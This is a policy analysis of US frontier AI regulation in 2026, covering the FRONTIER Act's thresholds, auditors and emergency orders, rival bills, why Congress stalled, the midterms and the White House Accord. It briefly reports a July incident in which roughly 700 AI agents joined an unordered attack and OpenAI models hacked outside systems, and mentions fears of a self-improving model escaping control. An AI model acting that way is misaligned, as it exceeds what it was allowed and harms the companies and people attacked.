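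If the auditor (the IVO) decided that the break-in had invalidated its earlier approval of OpenAI's safeguards, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report to OpenAI and the under secretary. OpenAI would then have seven days to respond. The under secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time. If the IVO thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

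The commerce secretary could suspend a model or restrict particular uses of it after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk." This means a present or approaching risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. No one outside has shown that the break-in came near those figures, so the secretary would have to argue that the next one could. That argument would have some basis, because about 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered, but it could be challenged.

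The secretary can act on a preliminary view first and make the full finding later. Suppose the secretary had served a provisional order on 22 July that banned OpenAI from running hacking tests with agents until it could isolate them properly:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before 22 July | OpenAI gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing that there is no time |
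| 22 July | The order takes effect |
| 1 August | Last day for OpenAI to request a hearing |
| 31 August | Last day for the secretary to rule, if OpenAI waited until 1 August to ask |
| 5 September | The provisional order expires, unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order |
| 4 December | A final order issued on 5 September expires, unless the secretary makes a new finding and renews it |

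Violating the order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations could bring up to ten years in prison. OpenAI could challenge the provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds, so it might have to obey for more than six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. It could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

This is still much more protection than Anthropic got in June. The secretary would have to describe the danger, say what would end the order, show the developer the evidence, and notify Congress within three days. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That clause seems to be a response to the letter that shut down Fable 5, which Obernolte had questioned, although the sponsors' summary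 does not mention the letter. But an official could still use export controls to restrict a model by giving another reason, such as espionage.

The bill does much less to prevent a break-in. It does not require developers to isolate agents during tests. A company must explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, but it could comply by describing a careless process and following it. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, was trying in August to add language on containing models and wanted a committee to take up the bill in September, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

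### Models that fall below the line

All of these duties depend on the threshold of 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 had been trained with fewer operations than this. He added that some of these models had advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

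The bill counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It does not clearly count the computation a developer spends on running a larger model to produce training data for a smaller one. These four invented companies show how the rules would work:

| Company | Largest model | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
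| A | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $40 billion | All of them, including an IVO |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | $200 million | $2 billion | Framework, yearly audit, registration, release and incident reports |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | None | $6 billion | Release and incident reports only |
| D | 9 × 10^25 | $20 billion | $40 billion | None |

Company D is as rich as Company A and might have a better model, but it has no duties to the government. Obernolte's office argued for tying duties to research spending, which is a sensible way to identify serious developers, but spending counts only after a company has trained a model above the threshold. Company C, a laboratory that does its research in private and sells nothing, would never need a framework. If it released no models, it would only have to report incidents.

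Anthropic would probably not be in Company D's position. Kaplan wrote about most, but not all, of the year's models, and a company is a frontier developer from the time it trains one model above the line. Anthropic would then need a framework and an IVO. But the framework has to cover only its frontier models, and the same limit applies to release reports, incident reports and emergency orders. If one of its smaller models broke into a company, the law would not require a report. An emergency order can cover a smaller model only if the developer made it from a model already under an order, for example by training it on that model's outputs.

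The under secretary could not fix this, because the bill lets the official raise the threshold but not lower it. Raising it would help if ordinary models grew past 10^26 operations and small companies were burdened with paperwork. Kaplan's statement points to the opposite danger, that dangerous models will come to need less computation. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations this year, and better methods cut that by two-thirds by next year. A developer could then build the same ability with exactly 10^26 operations and be outside the law, which covers only models that use more.

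The July bill could also stop states from regulating the models it leaves out. Its preemption clause refers to any "AI model," not only to frontier models, so California could not lower its own threshold to require risk disclosures for a model that the federal law does not cover. Trahan's change to a federal floor would matter most here, because it would let a state cover these models without waiting for Congress.

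A July bill posted on the website of Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board (U.S. Senate, 2026). It defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This definition would cover efficient models as well as expensive ones, but it would be harder to apply than one based on computing power, which a developer can measure before training ends. A developer may not know what a model can do until it has tested it, and companies and officials will disagree about what counts as a serious risk.

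A law could cover every new model from the biggest spenders, whatever its size, and exempt those that tests show to be harmless. The proposal that Anthropic's Amodei made in June also used computing power to decide which models must face outside tests. If lawmakers set his threshold at 10^26 operations, most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year would not have to be tested.

### Company frameworks and private auditors

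Much of the FRONTIER Act started as company practice. In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers promise in advance which safeguards they would adopt as their models became more dangerous. Anthropic published the first such policy the same month, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later wrote their own. In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required companies to write and follow a safety protocol. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but SB 53 created a similar duty in 2025.

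The FRONTIER Act closely follows California's SB 53. It lists nearly the same contents for a framework, in almost the same order, and repeats most of California's definition of catastrophic risk, including two exceptions that the June draft lacked. The phrase that starts the 72-hour clock, about learning facts that support a "reasonable belief," goes back to SB 1047. Industry and its evaluators invented the framework, and legislators later made it a legal duty. When legislators tried to do this in 2024, OpenAI and Google objected, although both had frameworks of their own.

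Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a version of licensed private auditors in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Clark was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Under the proposal, a government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. AI companies must hire one of these regulators, which compete to find the cheapest and most effective methods. The nonprofit Fathom later campaigned for the idea, and Dean Ball published his own version in 2025. That year, California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced the idea as a bill, SB 813.

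The FRONTIER Act's grounds for revoking an auditor's license closely resemble those in SB 813. They include a misleading plan, lost independence from the AI industry, and methods that new technology has made obsolete. The drafters very probably worked from SB 813 or a text based on it. This does not show that an AI company asked Obernolte or Trahan for the provision.

Ball's proposal and SB 813 both offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits, which was the part companies had most reason to want. The FRONTIER Act gives developers no such protection. Instead, it would make auditors immune from almost all claims over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by an auditor's willful misconduct, a standard taken from the law that shields makers of emergency vaccines. Without some protection, few firms might be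 willing to audit a frontier developer, because a single disaster could bankrupt an auditor. But immunity this broad leaves auditors with little legal risk if they are careless.

There are good reasons to build on company practice. Frameworks already exist, so developers could comply sooner than they could with rules an agency had to invent. Companies can also change their methods as the technology changes, which Congress could not do quickly. Making their promises enforceable would also prevent them from quietly dropping an inconvenient safeguard shortly before a release.

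The objection is that companies would then write the standards they are judged by. As with SB 53, a vague promise is harder to break than a detailed one, so the law could lead careful companies to promise less.

The July bill addresses this in two ways that SB 53 does not. The under secretary sets minimum requirements for every framework, and for very large developers an IVO judges whether the safeguards are adequate. How well the minimum requirements work depends on who holds the office, because the bill tells the under secretary which topics to cover but sets no minimum standard for any of them. An official who disliked regulation could write rules that any existing framework would pass.

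The second answer depends on what "adequate" means. Under both versions of the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill sets no upper limit on that risk, so a developer that expects its model to cure several diseases could argue that a sizable chance of disaster is acceptable, even though the people who bear the risk never agreed to it. No accepted method exists for calculating either the benefits or the risk. Each IVO proposes its own methods when it applies for a license, and the under secretary approves them.

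The developer also chooses and pays its IVO. Credit rating agencies had the same arrangement with issuers before the 2008 financial crisis, and they gave top grades to bad mortgage securities. The FRONTIER Act tries to limit the problem by requiring rules on conflicts of interest, a yearly government study of the auditors' independence, and the loss of an IVO's license if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough. An IVO can keep its license if it warned the developer and the developer ignored the warning, which gives auditors a reason to put warnings in writing. A stronger design would have the under secretary assign an auditor to each developer and collect the fees.

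The framework must draw on "widely-accepted" industry approaches as well as national and international ones. Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, which the developers founded, could therefore shape what the law requires of them. This is more worrying for decisions about how much danger is acceptable than for technical details such as how to protect model weights.

### Other designs

Several rival proposals would rely less on what companies write for themselves:

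| Proposal | Main requirement or power | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Developers must take part in an Energy Department testing program before they deploy an advanced model | Senate bill, introduced in September 2025 |
| AI Safety Board bill (Democrats) | Developers give the board access to a model 45 days before release | Bill |
| Kennedy's bill; Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Shutdown of dangerous AI | Two separate bills |
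| Ted Cruz (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) and John Thune (R) | A duty of care, a power to block unsafe models, and preemption of state laws | Unpublished Senate draft |
| SAFE AI Act: Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) | Broad AI safety legislation | Outline, 19 November 2026 |

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill differs most from the FRONTIER Act. Government experts would test each covered model, and a developer that deployed one without taking part in the testing would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department makes some sense as the agency in charge because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and already has scientists who can work with classified weapons information. However, the bill uses the same 10^26 threshold, so most of this year's Claude models would also be exempt from its tests.

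A Senate bill in the previous Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and cloud computing. The AI Safety Board bill would give the government 45 days to review a model before release, compared with 30 days in Trump's voluntary program. A fixed period is useful only if the reviewers have enough staff to test a model in that time and the power to act on what they find. The FRONTIER Act would give officials the power to act but no fixed period for review before release, so they might not examine a dangerous model until the public already had it.

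Senate negotiators want to let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft also includes a duty of care, a general legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. This would answer the objection that companies set their own test, because a court could find a developer careless even if it had fully followed its own framework. But courts usually apply such a duty after the harm has happened, and developers would have to guess what a judge will consider reasonable for such a new technology. The draft would also override state AI laws. How good a trade this is for the public depends on which state laws it would override and how strong the federal duty is. The negotiators have not published the text that would settle either point.

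Moran's office has also proposed a narrower AI Incident Reporting Act. Under that bill, a developer would file a quick first report and add details as it learned them, according to the Office of Rep. Moran. The FRONTIER Act lets developers amend their reports but does not require follow-up. A report on the break-in written in the first 72 hours would have been badly incomplete, since outside investigators needed AI agents to get through the material.

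The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released their outline on the same day as Trahan's update (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An outline can attract support more easily than a bill because it postpones divisive choices, such as the exact threshold, who pays the auditor, and what happens to the state laws.

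## Why no frontier AI bill has passed

By early December 2026, neither chamber of Congress had passed any of these bills. Most bills fail. Members introduce more than 10,000 in a two-year Congress, and only a few hundred become law. But the frontier AI bills had some unusual advantages. They had sponsors from both parties, the July break-in had given supporters a concrete example, and by September Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for federal rules.

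### Where the bills stopped

A bill normally starts in a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold a markup, the session where members amend the bill and vote on it. Party leaders then decide whether it gets floor time. The Senate can skip most of these steps by unanimous consent, but a single senator's objection blocks this.

| Stage | Who can stop a bill | What happened to frontier AI bills in 2026 |
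|---|---|---|
| Committee | The chair | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sat in Senate Commerce. Cruz and Klobuchar's draft got no markup before the election |
| House floor | The Speaker and the majority leader | The Speaker planned no action before the House left in September |
| Senate floor time | The majority leader | Republican leaders did not expect a vote |
| Unanimous consent | Any senator | Rand Paul stopped Kennedy's bill on 16 September, and Cruz stopped Warner's on 29 September |
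| Filibuster | 41 senators | No bill got this far |
| President's signature | The president, unless two-thirds of both chambers override him | No bill got this far |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has been pending longest. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the day they introduced it, and wtfvote.us' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since. Cruz, who chairs the committee, was working on a competing bill. In September 2026, the two sponsors wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, arguing that industry-led evaluations "are not enough," according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

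The FRONTIER Act had trouble with House leaders before it was introduced. When Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in June, Majority Leader Scalise said he would look to Guthrie, the Energy and Commerce Committee chairman, for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. Subramanyam, a cosponsor, had hoped for a markup in September, but Roll Call found mid-month that no AI safety bill had enough support to reach the floor.

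Narrower AI bills have done better. On 13 January 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or spread them, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The bill targets individuals who misuse AI, not the developers of the most capable models.

The annual defense bill is one of the few bills that could still carry AI rules before this Congress ends. By mid-October the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The House version's AI incident reporting program applies within the Pentagon. Export controls were also still under discussion in late November, when Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, criticized the Commerce Department's dealings with Nvidia. Neither the reporting program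 nor export controls would give frontier developers general safety duties in the United States, so the defense bill would do that only if negotiators added something much broader.

### What Trump and congressional leaders said in September

In a series of posts on Monday, 14 September, two days after Amodei urged a slower pace, Trump called the idea that AI might take over the world or destroy humanity a "HOAX." He said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," and that the country already had one. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang during a podcast interview that day, and that the two agreed there was too much alarm about AI.

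Trump had met Altman the week before, during a Republican convention in Dallas, according to a person familiar with the meeting. If Altman raised his concerns there, they had no visible effect.

In one of the posts, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." The same day, Vice President Vance compared the companies' requests to a Trojan horse. Trump thought the companies were asking for something that would ruin them, while Vance suspected nearly the opposite, that it would help them. Both views are reasons to turn the companies down, but they offer little evidence about whether the danger is real.

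On 15 September, Speaker Mike Johnson announced that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House. They met on 29 September, the day the six companies signed the Accord. Johnson stood with Trump, Huang, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg and promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

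Johnson had already explained why he saw no need for legislation. On 15 September he said that the companies' fears about human extinction were overstated and that in any case "they can self-police, they can self-regulate." He also said that a company could slow down if it wanted to, but that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its lead over China.

Johnson's argument overlooks most of what had been proposed. The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require disclosures, audits or tests, and neither would impose a general moratorium. Johnson also did not address Amodei's argument that rivals would have to slow down together.

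CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the coming six-week recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. He had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before the recess.

Senate Republicans were less dismissive than Trump, but few were in a hurry. Several told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch on 15 September. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is retiring, rejected the word "hoax." He wanted the industry to start its own "Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself and what consequences a company should face for ignoring the rules. Congress could then write some of those rules into law. The FRONTIER Act came about in roughly this way, since many of its duties began as company policies. Tillis left open who would act if the companies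 failed to agree or agreed on rules that were too weak.

Hawley approved of the government's existing tests and wanted them to continue. He said the administration was doing some testing informally and that he would like to "firm it up." He was understating, perhaps deliberately, his bill with Blumenthal, which would make the tests compulsory.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted more than any of them. She opposed a light-touch law, as well as overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. On the Senate floor she called for strong federal standards and independent testing, and asked her colleagues to stop saying that the industry could do what it wanted.

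### Two attempts to skip the line

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent on 16 September. The bill would have required anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a "kill switch" to shut the model down, which the company, not the government, would control. Kennedy warned that a model able to improve itself might escape human control.

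Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in a program that analyzes drug prescriptions. Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy rejected this because another study could mean more delay, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), which drew on reporting by The Hill.

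Paul had a fair point about scope, because the reach of such a bill depends on what counts as an "advanced" model. But senators would normally argue about that definition in a markup, so his objection is a much better reason to hold one than to do nothing. Careful drafting could easily exclude a prescription checker.

The second attempt came on 29 September, when Warner asked the Senate to pass the AI Safety Board bill, formally the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported that Warner promised to keep pushing but expected Congress not to return until after the 3 November election. Two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate.

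Cruz was still negotiating his own bill, which would override state AI laws, and Warner's request would have sent a Democratic alternative to the House with no recorded vote. Either fact would be enough to explain Cruz's objection, so the objection is weak evidence of his views on a safety board. Neither attempt shows how many senators would have voted for the bills, because a single senator can object and the rest may have supported the sponsor or opposed the bill without saying so.

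### Why Cruz and Klobuchar stalled

The most promising talks in the Senate involved Thune, the Republican leader, Cruz and Klobuchar. Aides said the bill under discussion built on an AI innovation and accountability bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. On 15 September Thune called the new bill the "right approach" but wondered aloud whether it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, saw no solution close to a vote and noted that little time was left.

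Two weeks later the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying he was frustrated and that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill." Any markup would have to wait for the lame duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

The negotiators have not said publicly which clause divided them. The most likely is preemption, because the draft would override state laws, and that was Democrats' main complaint about the House draft. Klobuchar also had to win her own party's support. Cantwell, the Democrat whose support would have counted most in committee, was outside the negotiations, though she had given feedback in the past and her conditions were public. A federal duty strong enough to satisfy her might have lost Cruz Republican votes.

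Democrats may also have had less reason to settle as the election approached, since a win would let them write the next draft themselves. But no negotiator has given this reason, and Klobuchar's willingness to keep working with Cruz until late September suggests it is not the full explanation.

### Six explanations

The dispute over preemption is the best documented. The House Democrats' AI commission said that the June draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment" and could not be the basis for productive talks. Groups including the AFL-CIO, the country's largest labor federation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the draft's override of state laws. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) also quotes Scalise, who wanted preemption to stop what he called "bad local policies." Sponsors therefore lose Democrats if they include preemption and risk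 losing Republican leaders if they leave it out.

The dispute over preempting state law does not fully explain why no bill has passed. Paul's stated objection to Kennedy's bill concerned search engines and doctors, not state law. Hawley has fought preemption, and his own bill still got no vote. The dispute also doesn't explain why Congress couldn't pass something smaller, such as a duty to report incidents, and leave the question of state law for later.

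White House opposition explains the House's behavior in September better. Johnson made the same argument about China as Trump, and a Speaker gains little by sending a president of his own party a bill the president has just mocked. Through his posts, Trump also told Republican senators that backing the bill would be a political risk.

Yet the House Democrats' AI commission had rejected the Obernolte draft three months before those posts. Four Republican senators, Cruz, Hawley, Kennedy and Thune, were working on AI safety bills in September despite the president's opposition. Congress also passed no frontier safety law in 2023 or 2024, even though the president then favored oversight. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, spent part of that period holding closed-door meetings on AI. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), who had objected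 to the private meetings at the time, call them a consequential mistake.

Industry lobbying is the explanation that changed most during the year. The public positions of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer fit the claim that AI companies blocked the rules. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as meeting "political intransigence" in Washington. Lobbyists may still have influenced which bills Republicans would consider, more than any single decision to stop one. Nvidia's chief executive told the president what he wanted to hear, trade groups had spent years asking for preemption, and Republicans kept insisting that industry help shape any federal standard. Neither Paul nor Cruz is on record as objecting at a company's request.

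Companies also had reasons to hedge between the two parties. A few days after the Accord, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress, even though the White House had just received them warmly. A company in that position might tell both parties that it supports safety rules but do very little to help a particular bill.

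Committees and their members have repeatedly competed with one another, and members who want to write the law themselves have less reason to help pass someone else's bill. Scalise preferred Guthrie to Obernolte, Cantwell was not part of Cruz's talks, and the House Democrats' AI commission was preparing its own framework when it turned down Trahan's. Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, said the commission spoke only for itself and not for the party leadership. He agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent but wanted a broader consensus first, and promised Jeffries a framework by the end of the year.

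Committee rivalry probably slowed legislation more than it stopped it. Committees fight over most large bills. Party leaders can settle those fights when they want a result, but in 2026 House Republican leaders did not want one enough to choose a bill.

Lawmakers most readily blamed the election calendar. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, which was why he tried something short. The House was about to leave for six weeks, so he was right that a broader bill could not pass in September.

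The calendar does not explain why no bill passed in the previous eight months, though. Obernolte and Trahan had a full draft by 4 June, and Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill eight months before that. Kennedy also thought a broader bill was unlikely to pass in the lame duck session, even after the election. Lawmakers who dislike a bill often find it easier to object to the schedule.

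Members of Congress also disagree about the danger. Johnson thinks the extinction warnings are exaggerated, and Paul wants to study the subject first. On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why lawmakers are panicking when they could use existing laws, and suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending money so quickly. If that is right, a law to slow development could help the companies' finances more than it helps the public.

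However, doubt about extinction is a poor reason to oppose every bill. The agents did attack Hugging Face, and a lawmaker who is unsure how serious the risk is has a good reason to want incident reports and independent tests. Disagreement about the risk also cannot explain why senators who took it seriously, from Hawley to Warner, backed different bills.

The main reasons no frontier AI bill has passed are that preemption divided the people who wanted a law and that the president's opposition removed much of the pressure on Republican leaders to unite them. The calendar then set a deadline that everyone could miss without much embarrassment. Lobbying may have contributed to both main causes, but the floor fights of 2026 are not good evidence of how much.

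A simpler possible explanation is that the July break-in was not a big enough crisis. Congress now passes few large bipartisan laws, and Solender notes that it tends to pass them after crises. His examples include the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. The break-in alarmed many people who follow AI, but it injured nobody.

### What the midterms changed

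Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November election and will control them from 3 January 2027. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote on 19 November that his party "could hold as many as 56 seats" in the Senate, after winning in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas. In an NBC exit poll that Hickok and Rotenberg cite, more than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined two issues, so the result includes people who were mainly angry about a local data center. Even so, the result makes doing nothing look riskier than it did in September.

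Democrats will now control several of the stages at which the 2026 bills stopped. Jeffries, the Speaker-designate, will be able to give a bill floor time, and he had already praised Trahan's work in September. Cantwell would normally take over the Commerce Committee from Cruz, which would give her conditions on preemption much more weight. Trahan's new position, that federal law should be a floor, may also make it easier for the House Democrats who rejected her June draft to support her.

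Democrats haven't settled who will lead their work on AI. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Schumer for Senate majority leader, and AI has become an issue in the contest. Hickenlooper asked both men for a "day-one plan" that would support outside evaluation of AI companies, and suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement. Van Hollen replied with a plan to require independent evaluations of the leading companies and hold developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The contest was still open at the end of November. In early December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) described the party as convinced that AI's rapid growth demanded action.

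Senators also disagree about what kind of committee should handle AI policy. On 29 September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate it (Keith, 2026). Senator Hickenlooper wrote a letter proposing a select committee that would "complement" the existing committees (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen prefers a joint committee with members from both chambers, and would have the existing committees oversee the industry as well.

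An AI committee's powers would matter more than its name. Congress can create a select committee that holds hearings and writes reports but cannot send a bill to the floor. House Democrats did this in 2019 with their committee on climate change, which also lacked subpoena power. An AI committee of that kind could build expertise that Congress badly needs and keep attention on the companies between incidents. It would still have to persuade Cantwell's committee, or its House counterpart, to take up its ideas. A committee with power over legislation would avoid this problem but meet more resistance from the existing committees. Kennedy's answer to Paul applies here too, since there would be no law during a year spent setting up a committee.

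Democrats control all but two of these obstacles, the filibuster and Trump's veto. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Cruz, Hawley, Kennedy and Thune have all worked on AI safety bills, but the four have never backed the same one, and Cruz wants the preemption that many Democrats reject. Democrats could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority if nearly all of them agreed, but Trump could still veto the bill.

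Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need the votes of 11 Republican senators, about a quarter of the total. In the House, a party with 230 seats would need 60 votes from the other side. Nothing in September suggests that so many Republicans would defy Trump over AI.

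Passing a bill in the lame duck session would not stop Trump from blocking it. If the bill reaches him within about ten days of Congress adjourning for good, he can veto it by leaving it unsigned, and Congress gets no chance to override him.

Democrats' best chance may be to attach safety duties to a bill that Trump and his party need. Congress overrode only one of his vetoes in his first term, on the defense bill in January 2021, when many Republicans put military funding ahead of loyalty to him. He could also sign a safety law in exchange for something he wants, most obviously preemption, which his administration has sought since 2025. Democrats have only just begun to agree among themselves on preemption.

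## The September 2026 accord and the record of voluntary promises

With the bills in Congress stalled, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing the country has to a common federal safety standard for frontier developers. Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, the day Cruz stopped Warner's safety bill in the Senate.

### From a summons to a signature

Speaker Johnson's summons to AI leaders on 15 September came at an awkward time for the administration, seven weeks before the midterms. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken that week, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

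The executives met Trump over a private lunch. Afterward he joined them on the White House driveway and took reporters' questions for about half an hour while they stood behind him. He called the document "almost like a constitution."

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. Sam Altman gave the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day.

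Amazon and Microsoft are not on the list, though both build their own models and signed the White House promises of 2023. Those promises also grew out of a meeting with chief executives. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* records that President Biden and his vice president brought together the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, two months before the companies signed.

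### Four layers of control

The Accord, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," is one page of text and one page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
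2. **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent party assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they identify.

The Accord's design closely resembles the one that American law imposes on financial reporting. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers of public companies to assess their financial controls, outside auditors of the larger companies to test them, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the auditors. But the Accord lacks three things that financial reporting has: accounting standards that the company didn't write, a federal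 board that registers and inspects audit firms, and prison terms for executives who knowingly certify false reports.

The structure could still be useful. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the Accord, such warnings should also reach independent directors, who could overrule the executives. Whether they would do so depends on how independent they are. Zuckerberg, for instance, controls most of the votes at Meta and can replace its board.

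### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding," but a moral duty is not normally enough to make a promise legally enforceable. American courts generally enforce a promise when each side gives something in exchange, or sometimes when a person reasonably relied on it and lost out. The companies received no contract or legal protection for signing, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that the government announced no way to enforce the commitments. Trump co-signed the Accord, but a president's signature does not make a company's promise legally binding.

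Trump said that the government would catch people who misuse AI, and he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency with the clearest power to act against companies that break their promises.

The text also says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into "laws or regulations," and that the signatories are committed to them regardless. The sentence sets no date or condition for legislation, but having agreed to it, signatories will find it harder to argue later that a law requiring the same four layers would be unworkable.

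People who signed or promoted the document read it differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed it was only "a start," while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. For Sacks, that was the goal, but Amodei wanted a statute and outlined one two months later.

Calling the accord "a start" does not commit a company to supporting a law, however. Zuckerberg used the same words on the driveway, and Meta has not asked for a law like the one Amodei proposes.

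Outside experts were divided along similar lines. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute calls the Accord in many ways a positive step toward a self-regulatory standard, though he thinks it leaves other questions open. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026), who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. His objection is hard to answer from the Accord's text, which leaves the companies to define almost every important term.

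### The Super Intelligence Force

After the lunch, Trump told reporters he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, with Jay Clayton as chair and Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael as vice chairs. Vice President Vance, Defense Secretary Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Bessent also serve, according to *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026). Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, advise from outside the government.

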